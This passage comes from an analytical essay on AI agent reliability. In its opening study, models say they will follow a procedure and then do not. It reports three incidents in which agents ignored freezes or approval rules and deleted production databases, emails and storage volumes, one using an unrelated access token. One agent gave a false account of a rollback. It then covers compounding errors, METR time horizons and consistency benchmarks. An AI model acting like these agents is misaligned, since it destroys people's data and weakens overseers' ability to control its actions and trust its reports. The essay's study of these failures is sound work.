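In Wang's poker games, the models nearly always did what they had just said they would do. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, found the opposite in a file-checking task. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, were told to check 50 files by opening each one, but they also had a tool that could process the files in one batch. Under the default wording, none of them followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure ten times out of ten and then used the batch tool every time.

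The two results are compatible. A model playing poker states a decision and carries it out with a single action in the same response, while a model that promises to read 50 files has to take 50 tedious actions with a quicker method available throughout. When Shin removed the batch tool, compliance rose from 0% to 75%. One correcting message fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it, so the models could generally do the work.

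Compliance also depended heavily on wording. When the request explicitly said "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, though GPT-4o still never did. The zero compliance rates therefore reflect default behavior rather than a fixed inability to follow procedures. All of these models are also old.

Shin attributes the gap between stating rules and following them to training that rewarded what models wrote without checking how they did the work. Another comparison in the study fits this explanation. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when told to, but only 4% masked personal information before analysing it, even though no batch tool was available. The answer shows whether a model wrote a reason, but usually not whether it skipped the masking step. Shin also offers a proof that the gap is inevitable when the reward depends only on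 text. But a reward that ignores the procedure is equally compatible with following it, and none of the main experiments varied the reward.

Shin has better support for the argument that text alone isn't reliable evidence of whether a model followed a procedure. Nine people read the output of 29 pairs of sessions without seeing the tool calls. The majority correctly identified none of the 15 items in which the model had complied. Software that read the log of tool calls was right at least 95% of the time. A shop owner who requires a stock check before every refund should therefore look in the log for the call to the stock database, rather than rely on the agent's message.

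### Three incidents

Public incidents show the harm these failures can do, but they are less useful for working out why the failures happen, because nobody controlled the conditions. The incidents also differ from one another more than a reader would guess from the headlines.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Its instructions clearly covered the deletion, but although it was working in development, it still had permission to change the production database, which held the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that this "should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating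 development from production databases.

The agent's reason for running the command is much less clear. It said it had panicked when database queries came back empty. The empty results might well have led it to attempt a repair, which would be consistent with the experiments on context, but the only direct evidence for this explanation is the agent's own account.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to a personal inbox. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but in the larger personal inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. It had permission to delete messages without a separate approval step. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

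The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction. When a session grows too long for the model to read in full, the surrounding software replaces older parts with a summary, which can leave out a rule. If Yue is right, the rule was no longer in the prompt when the model began deleting, so the model didn't ignore it. This would also explain why the problem didn't appear in the test inbox, since a small inbox might never trigger compaction. It wouldn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, although it is unclear whether the model read those messages before its next deletion.

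Engineers can prevent this kind of loss by adding the rule to the prompt again after every compaction, but this doesn't prevent overrides like Haiku's. Requiring approval in the email software would address both problems.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held live data, and deleting it also deleted its backups.

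The rule in this case was less clear than the coverage implied. The agent later quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. A sensible engineer would have applied the same caution to the volume, but a program that enforced the instruction literally would have allowed the deletion. The failure was partly due to an incomplete instruction and partly due to the agent acting without authorisation.

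The permissions are better documented. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms that the token gave access to the whole account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the command the agent used took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to that command.

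Abdelwahab also remarks that "a next word predictor" will do what a next-word predictor does. The incident doesn't test that explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and a person who made the same wrong guess with the same token could have destroyed the same data. Crane concludes, more practically, that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the controls belong in the software that receives the command.

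### What an apology can show

After the deletions, the Replit and PocketOS agents wrote apologies that sound like confessions. Replit's agent told Lemkin that the deletion was "a catastrophic failure on my part" and, according to Tom's Hardware, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The PocketOS agent listed the principles it had violated. These statements may not be reliable accounts of why the agents acted, even though each agent seems to be the only witness.

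However, a model produces an apology in the same way as any other text. By then, its prompt contains the damage, usually the rule, and a question from an angry user. People in that position apologise, and post-training encourages models to accept correction, so a confession is likely regardless of what caused the action. Evidence distinguishes two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other:

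new odds = old odds × (chance of the apology under A ÷ chance of the apology under B)

Suppose an agent would confess to ignoring a rule 95% of the time if it had read the rule and overridden it, and 90% of the time if compaction had removed the rule. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a confession would raise an owner's confidence that the agent had overridden the rule from 50% to only 51%. If compaction removed the rule, the user's question ("Why did you ignore my instruction?") puts it back into the prompt, and the agent can then apologise for breaking a rule it didn't have when it acted.

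An apology can still contain useful facts, such as the name of a command or file, that someone can check against the logs. But the agent may get even simple facts wrong. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the database, and Lemkin then recovered the data. According to product documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers "any database changes". If the agent was wrong about a feature of its own product, its report of panic deserves no more trust. "Panic" describes how a person might behave after seeing an empty database, and it doesn't identify any process in the model.

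Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence than an apology, because it can influence the action, as the added sentences did in the grid experiment. It is still incomplete evidence, because in the same experiment the choice was usually settled well before it appeared in the text.

The most useful evidence would be the exact prompt when the agent acted, and reruns that change one thing at a time. For the inbox, an engineer could restore a copy of the session and run it 100 times with the instruction in the summary and 100 times without it. The PocketOS reruns could add a rule against deleting storage volumes. If deletions stopped only when the rule was present, the missing rule would be the likely cause. If they continued despite the rule, the agent would be failing to act on a rule it had. Nobody appears to have published such a test for any of the three incidents.

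## Do small errors add up over long tasks?

A refund agent makes one decision when it handles one customer, but hundreds when it reconciles a month of refunds with the bank statement. One mistake in the running total can make the final figure wrong, so even a very low error rate per step might make success unlikely on jobs like this.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, turned this worry into an argument against language models in general. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most-cited version to a 2022 paper by LeCun. In a March 2023 debate, LeCun put the conclusion on a slide: "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed."

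### The arithmetic

Suppose a model has a chance e of leaving the correct path at each step. Its chance of still being on the path after n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, the formula gives 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and about 0.004% after 1,000. It assumes that errors are equally likely at every step and independent of each other, and that the model never recovers from one. As Miranda points out, the algebra is correct, but whether real systems satisfy those assumptions is an open question.

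The same formula gives a horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a chosen success rate s. Write p for the accuracy per step, which is 1 − e. Setting pᴴ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln s ÷ ln p

| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

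The 50% horizon is always about 69 times the 99% horizon, because the ratio of ln 0.5 to ln 0.99 doesn't depend on p, the chance of success at each step. So a model that finishes half of its 69-step jobs can complete only one-step jobs with 99% reliability.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the formula. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of short questions, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. Progress can therefore appear to slow on short tests while the length of task that models can complete keeps growing exponentially.

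The formula gives the chance of making no errors, so it matters only where one error spoils the whole job. But if an agent with a 1% error rate decides separate refunds for 10,000 customers, it makes about 100 wrong decisions, and the other 9,900 customers are unaffected.

### A task with nothing to plan

On most long tasks, it is hard to tell whether a model failed because it made a slip or because it didn't know what to do. Sinha and colleagues removed the second possibility by giving the model all the knowledge and the whole plan. The prompt contains a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total:

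```
alarm = 88    coach = −31    doubt = −64    cable = −32

turn    word     correct total
1       alarm         88
2       coach         57
3       doubt         −7
4       cable        −39
```

The team first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance that every total so far was correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

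The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They did worse when they had to keep a running total, and worse still when they also had to look up the numbers. In Dai and Fan's counting test, models also lost track of a quantity they had to keep updating.

Accuracy also fell as the task went on. The team counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early mistake therefore couldn't make later turns count as errors, but the models still got more of the later turns wrong. The error rate here rose over the task, which is worse for the models than the constant rate LeCun assumed.

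### Errors that lead to more errors

The decline could come from the length of the conversation, since models tend to do worse with long inputs, or from the model's own mistakes building up in it. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones, controlled the proportion of wrong ones, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The length stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

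Both explanations were partly right. With a completely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length caused some of the decline. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 if the history was correct. But larger size didn't eliminate the other effect, which the team calls self-conditioning. Even these models became steadily less accurate as the share of planted errors in the history rose.

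Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction is why a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. A model trained to predict the most likely next token learns to infer what kind of text it is continuing, so after a page of wrong sums, it may well produce another wrong one. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, so developers wouldn't want to remove it. Pretraining on human text also gives the model little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

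The experiment shows that errors in the history cause more errors, but it doesn't test where this tendency came from. The best clue is that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about equally accurate on turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task correctly rather than continue the text. Or the models may have relied less on the history, since their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers and the software deleted that reasoning after each turn.

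Another result partly favours the second explanation. When the team showed an ordinary model only its most recent turns, it kept going for much longer without retraining. Asking ordinary models to reason in steps did not remove the effect. Asking them to recheck their earlier totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up the space available for text, and accuracy later collapsed.

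The easiest precaution for a refund desk is to start a new session for each customer, so that a refund wrongly granted in the morning doesn't stay in the prompt all afternoon. A single long job is harder to protect because the agent needs some of its history, and deleting text can also delete a rule, as may have happened to the agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that this had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in a simulated household. An agent that doesn't know how to do a task will also repeat its mistakes, so these percentages are probably too high as estimates of self-conditioning.

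Reasoning made an even bigger difference to how much a model could do in a single turn. The team measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini's about one in 540. These results are from 2025, and the companies behind the four reasoning models have all released stronger models since.

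### When errors can be repaired

LeCun's third assumption, that a model can't recover from an error, is the easiest to challenge. Reasoning models often write a wrong intermediate answer and then correct it. Letting models write more before they answer also often makes them more accurate, whereas if errors could only accumulate, a longer answer would always be less likely to be right.

A more careful version of LeCun's argument concerns the text as a whole. Suppose a model's probabilities differ from those of human writers by an average of 0.01 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens the difference adds up to 10 nats, so a typical text from the model is about 22,000 times as probable under the model as under the human distribution. As the text grows, it becomes less like the training data, and the model may be unable to correct the drift.

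This is correct as mathematics, but an unusual text isn't necessarily wrong. There are many ways to write a correct refusal, and the agent doesn't need to choose one that a human clerk would have chosen. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes a related point in a general theory of how errors spread. An exact-match measure counts every changed word as drift, while a measure based on meaning allows paraphrases and counts drift only once the model writes something that rules out the right answer. On some tasks, checks along the way can also slow the spread of errors.

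Repair still has to happen often enough to keep up with new errors. Miranda proposes modelling this with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a model that is on track goes off it with probability e, and a model that is off track gets back with probability r. If gₙ is the chance of being on track after n steps, then

gₙ₊₁ = (1 − e) gₙ + r (1 − gₙ)

The first term covers runs that stay on track and the second covers runs that return to it. Starting from g₀ = 1, the solution is

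gₙ = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula again. With any repair at all, the second term dies away and success levels off at r/(e + r) instead of falling to zero. Here is the chance of being on track when e is 1%:

| Steps | No repair | r = 1% | r = 10% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 94% | 98% |
| 69 | 50% | 62% | 91% | 98% |
| 300 | 5% | 50% | 91% | 98% |
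| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 91% | 98% |

A model that repairs errors at least as often as it makes them never falls below 50% reliability, so it has no 50% horizon. Staying above 99% indefinitely is much harder, because r has to be at least 99 times e. If e is 1%, the model would have to fix 99% of its errors at the next step, but if e is 0.1%, fixing about 10% per step is enough.

Some errors can't be repaired. An agent can correct a wrong total in its notes, but it can't recover a payment that the customer has already spent. Suppose that one error in 20 is irreparable and that the agent fixes every other error immediately. If e is 1%, the chance of an irreparable error is 0.05% per step. The chance of success then falls exponentially again, but the 50% horizon is 1,386 steps instead of 69. An approval step before each payment would lengthen the horizon further by catching errors while the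 agent can still correct them.

Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between language models with and without an exact checker, rather than between language models and other kinds of system. Miranda's example is Lean's checker, which lets a model redo any invalid step. The article sets out the question but reports no measurements. The running totals can't supply them either, because Sinha and colleagues counted a run as failed from its first wrong total, even if the model later recovered.

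### Time horizons on real tasks

The evaluation organisation METR measures how success falls with task length on more realistic work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the typical time skilled people take when they succeed at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the length at which a fitted curve gives the agent an even chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. METR also excludes jobs that split into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

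The original paper, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

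Estimates of the longest horizons are also the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model. METR warned that its older set of tasks couldn't give reliable figures above 16 hours, and the November update added longer ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about the human times barely affects the doubling time but could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

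This growth refutes the idea that compounding errors would keep language models to short tasks, but not the formula itself, because a falling error rate per step would produce the same growth. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a constant failure rate explains METR's data quite well. On this reading, an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person, so its success rate has a half-life, halving each time the task gets longer by a set number of minutes. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of steps.

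If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes. METR measured 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR released the figure. GPT-5 was therefore less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon would suggest under a constant failure rate. Overestimating or underestimating all the human times by the same factor can't explain the gap, because it would leave the ratio unchanged.

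The 99% horizon could be even further from the constant-failure-rate prediction, which is about two minutes for GPT-5. Extending METR's fitted curve would put it at about 30 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give another reason to doubt a constant failure rate. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the failure rate were constant, a model that completes 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute ones, because 30 minutes contains 15 two-minute stretches (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21). But human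 time may just be a poor guide to the number of risky steps in this range, since a person can spend 20 minutes reading something that a model processes at once.

### Which curves would tell the models apart?

This table compares four curves that all pass through GPT-5's 50% horizon. In the second column, the failure rate rises in proportion to the time already worked, as it might if errors led to more errors. In the third, the agent repairs errors at two thirds the rate it makes them, so success levels off at 40%. The last column shows METR's type of curve, drawn through the published 50% and 80% horizons.

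| Human time | Constant failure rate | Rising failure rate | Partial repair | Curve through GPT-5's horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 min | 92% | 99% | 88% | 84% |
| 34 min | 84% | 96% | 78% | 76% |
| 69 min | 71% | 84% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 h 17 min | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 h 34 min | 25% | 6% | 42% | 36% |
| 9 h 8 min | 6% | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| 18 h 16 min | 0.4% | 0% | 40% | 16% |

GPT-5's curve falls more slowly than it would if the failure rate were constant, and much more slowly than if the rate were rising. On short tasks, it is hard to distinguish from the curve that partial repair would produce. The two curves differ clearly only on tasks several times longer than the 50% horizon, and METR had few tasks that long in 2025. The type of curve METR fits also can't level off above zero, so its decline on the longest tasks isn't evidence against repair.

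A slow decline in success doesn't prove that agents repair their errors, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a similar decline. Suppose no error is ever repaired, but half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 2%. Overall success is 52% at 100 steps and 30% at 500, because nearly all the tasks that still succeed at 500 steps are easy ones. If every task had the same error rate and success was 52% at 100 steps, it would be only 4% at 500.

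GPT-5's results are good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every task of a given length carried the same risk, as a constant failure rate implies, GPT-5 would have had six identical results on fewer than 7% of these tasks, rather than on about two thirds. So GPT-5's success at this length depended more on which task it was given than on chance slips along the way. This counts against the half-life as an account of single tasks, though the half-life may still describe the average.

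METR's latest results also vary with the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This may be because a coding agent can run its program, see it fail and fix it, while an agent designing an evaluation gets no such signal. That explanation would fit the two-state model, but language models may also be worse at judgment itself.

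To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary only the length of a task, as Sinha and colleagues did, but let the agent go back and correct itself. In the shop's bank reconciliation, for example, an agent could reconcile 10, 100 and 1,000 refunds of the same kind, many times each, and the researchers could plot the logarithm of its success rate against the number of refunds. The line would be straight if the error rate were constant, bend downwards if errors led to more errors, and flatten if corrections kept up with errors.

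They could also put one wrong total in the agent's notes and track the agent over the next 20 steps. If errors are unrecoverable, every run would end with the wrong total. An agent with a 1% chance of making an error and a 10% chance of repairing one at each step would be free of errors at the end of 82% of runs. An agent prone to self-conditioning would make more new errors in those 20 steps than it does when its notes are correct.

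## Does reliability rise with capability?

METR's time horizons average over many tasks and runs, so they don't show whether an agent that handles a request correctly today will handle the same request correctly tomorrow, which a shop owner also needs to know.

Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of getting any given request right. Another always gets the same 90% of requests right and always fails on the rest. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish such agents with a score called outcome consistency. If p is an agent's success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is

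(2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average over all tasks.

| Agent | Average success | Outcome consistency | Five successes in a row on the same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every request | 90% | 0.64 | 59% |
| Always right on the same 90% of requests | 90% | 1 | 90% |

The second agent is much easier to manage, because the owner can find out which requests it gets wrong and give those to a person. But a high score doesn't mean an agent is any good, since one that fails every time also scores 1.

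The Princeton team borrows three other properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and separates them from average success. Robustness is whether an agent still succeeds when something irrelevant changes, such as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence helps identify its failures. Safety, in the team's narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks a constraint and how much harm results.

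### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent deals with airline customers who want refunds or changes to bookings. (τ-bench had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.)

Each agent attempted every task five times with the same prompt. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the order of fields in a database reply. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

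Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low even for the newest models. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

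Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved much more. But good calibration isn't enough to catch mistakes. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every request and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the owner decide which requests to check. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the agent's least confident answers worked no better than setting aside random ones.

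Tool failures and changed formats did little damage, but rewording the instructions considerably lowered some models' accuracy, especially on GAIA. The team thinks the effect was larger there because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, while a web-search agent that misreads a question slightly can end up taking completely different steps.

The newest models also broke far fewer of the rules that the team checked on τ-bench, such as verifying a customer's identity. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the most common violation.

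The overall trend is flat partly because of how the team built the score. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum. The team left out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster, so the large improvement in compliance doesn't count towards the score. The separate safety score has a similar problem. It multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity and 1 for high, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks gets the same score as one with severe violations in 1%.

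Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, that they tried only one agent setup on each, and that a language model judged the violations. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Running each task only five times has the same effect, because five runs often agree by chance. The first agent in the table above would score 0.71 on average instead of 0.64.

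### Would enough capability settle the matter?

Reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would be unnecessary for a model that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent. But they argue that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

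If an agent's average success rate is a, its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task lies between a⁵ and a. It is a⁵ if the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task, and a if it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

| Average success | Five in a row, lowest possible | Five in a row, highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 70% | 17% | 70% |
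| 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

Higher average success therefore guarantees more consistency, but the guarantee is weak until success is close to 100%. Average success also doesn't measure how severe the failures are. An agent that is right 99% of the time might, in the remaining 1%, refuse a valid refund or pay the same customer a hundred times.

### Models released since mid-2026

Newer tests mostly measure how often a model succeeds on all of several runs. Consistent failure earns no credit on this measure, which helps explain why small models do worse on it than on the Princeton score.

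The best evidence that reliability rises with capability comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), in which 19 models attempted 467 tasks involving long chains of calls to other software. Given five attempts at each task, every model solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share solved in all five attempts ranged from 42% to 86%. For the leading models, that share was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average score, while for GPT-5.4 mini it was 26.3 points below.

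On harder work, the leading models lose much more. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran each of its auditing tasks eight times.

| Model | Average run | All eight runs | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% | 7% | 64% |

GPT-6 Astra had the same average success rate as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved more tasks at least once and fewer tasks in all eight runs. GLM-5.2 averaged only 29%, yet it solved 16% of tasks in all eight runs, slightly more than Astra did.

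Astra was more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5 in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), however, a test of programming in unfamiliar code. Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus, although Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A model's consistency at one job therefore doesn't mean it will be consistent at another. Comparing total scores from repeated runs wouldn't reveal the problem either. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable total score, but its results on individual tasks varied the most and cancelled out in the total.

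*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, the closest test to a refund desk. The test has 507 tasks from businesses such as shops, hotels and insurers, including requests to change or refund part of an order. Software checks that the agent changed the right record and left everyone else's alone. Across 20 runs per task, Claude Opus 5 averaged a 66.5% success rate and succeeded in every run on 47.5% of tasks. Kimi K3 averaged 57.4% but succeeded in every run on only 17.6% of tasks.

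Opus 5 is much more like the agent that always solves the same tasks. If its risk of failure had been the same on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of them. About 71% of its successes came on tasks it never failed, compared with 31% for Kimi K3. A shop could give Opus 5 those tasks with some confidence, provided it could recognise them in advance.

Reliability also falls short on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The problems come in groups of four close variants, and each model attempted each variant four times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they got all 16 attempts right in only 85.8% of groups. If every attempt had the same 97% chance of success, that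 figure would have been 61%, so the failures were again concentrated in certain problems, mostly ones involving images.

These questions are harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because the Google team kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed. People got 90.8% of the original problems right, and the team didn't test whether the same person would succeed 16 times.

Stronger models tend to be more reliable. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on building games, found a correlation of 0.90 between models' ranking by average success and their ranking by success in all five runs. But the share of tasks solved in all five runs was about 31 points lower than the share solved at least once. Someone choosing an agent could reasonably use average scores to shortlist candidates, but not to estimate how often the chosen agent will fail on a repeated request.

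### Different answers at temperature zero

Random sampling is an obvious reason for runs to differ, but the same prompt can produce different text even with greedy decoding.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this to rounding. Computers store most numbers in a neural network with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, for example:

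```
(1,000 + 4) + 4  =  1,000 + 4  =  1,000
1,000 + (4 + 4)  =  1,000 + 8  =  1,010
```

In the first line, the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. In the second, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

Identical requests can give different results mainly because a server's workload varies. To save time, the server processes several people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its additions differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. A common explanation is that the many parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines shows that this isn't the main cause, since repeating the same calculation on the same processor gives exactly the same result.

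The rounding differences are tiny, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the chosen token only when the two highest scores are almost equal. But a long answer can contain many near-ties, and after one different token the model is continuing a different text. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the differences also carry over from one layer and one token to the next.

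Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

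An agent can still behave differently from one run to the next after this fix. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a customer-support agent to separate the sources of variation. The agent may retrieve a different passage of the refund policy, find that an order record has changed, or get no reply from a database. Each of these changes the model's next input, so even a perfectly repeatable model may take another action. To replay a run exactly, an engineer would need to save the prompt, the retrieved text, the tool results and the clock time.

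### A repeatable model can repeat its mistake

Suppose a customer writes on day 34 and mentions a hospital stay, and the model gives "refund" a slightly higher score than "refuse". On an ordinary server, rounding may change which one the model chooses from run to run. With the fix, the model always grants the refund, so its outcome consistency on this request rises to 1 and its success rate falls to 0.

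Repeatability makes the mistake easier to find and study, because an engineer can reproduce it and confirm that a change has removed it. But it applies only to identical inputs. If the next customer writes "I was in hospital" instead of "I had a hospital stay", the model receives different tokens and may produce a different decision. Repeatable calculations do not reduce the sensitivity to wording that the Princeton team found.

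### Are the failures random or systematic?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, asked whether failures become more systematic as models improve. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

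For a late refund request, count a refusal as 0 and a wrongful refund as 1. If the agent grants the refund with probability p, its average answer is p. The squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to p. Here are two agents that each grant 2% of late refunds:

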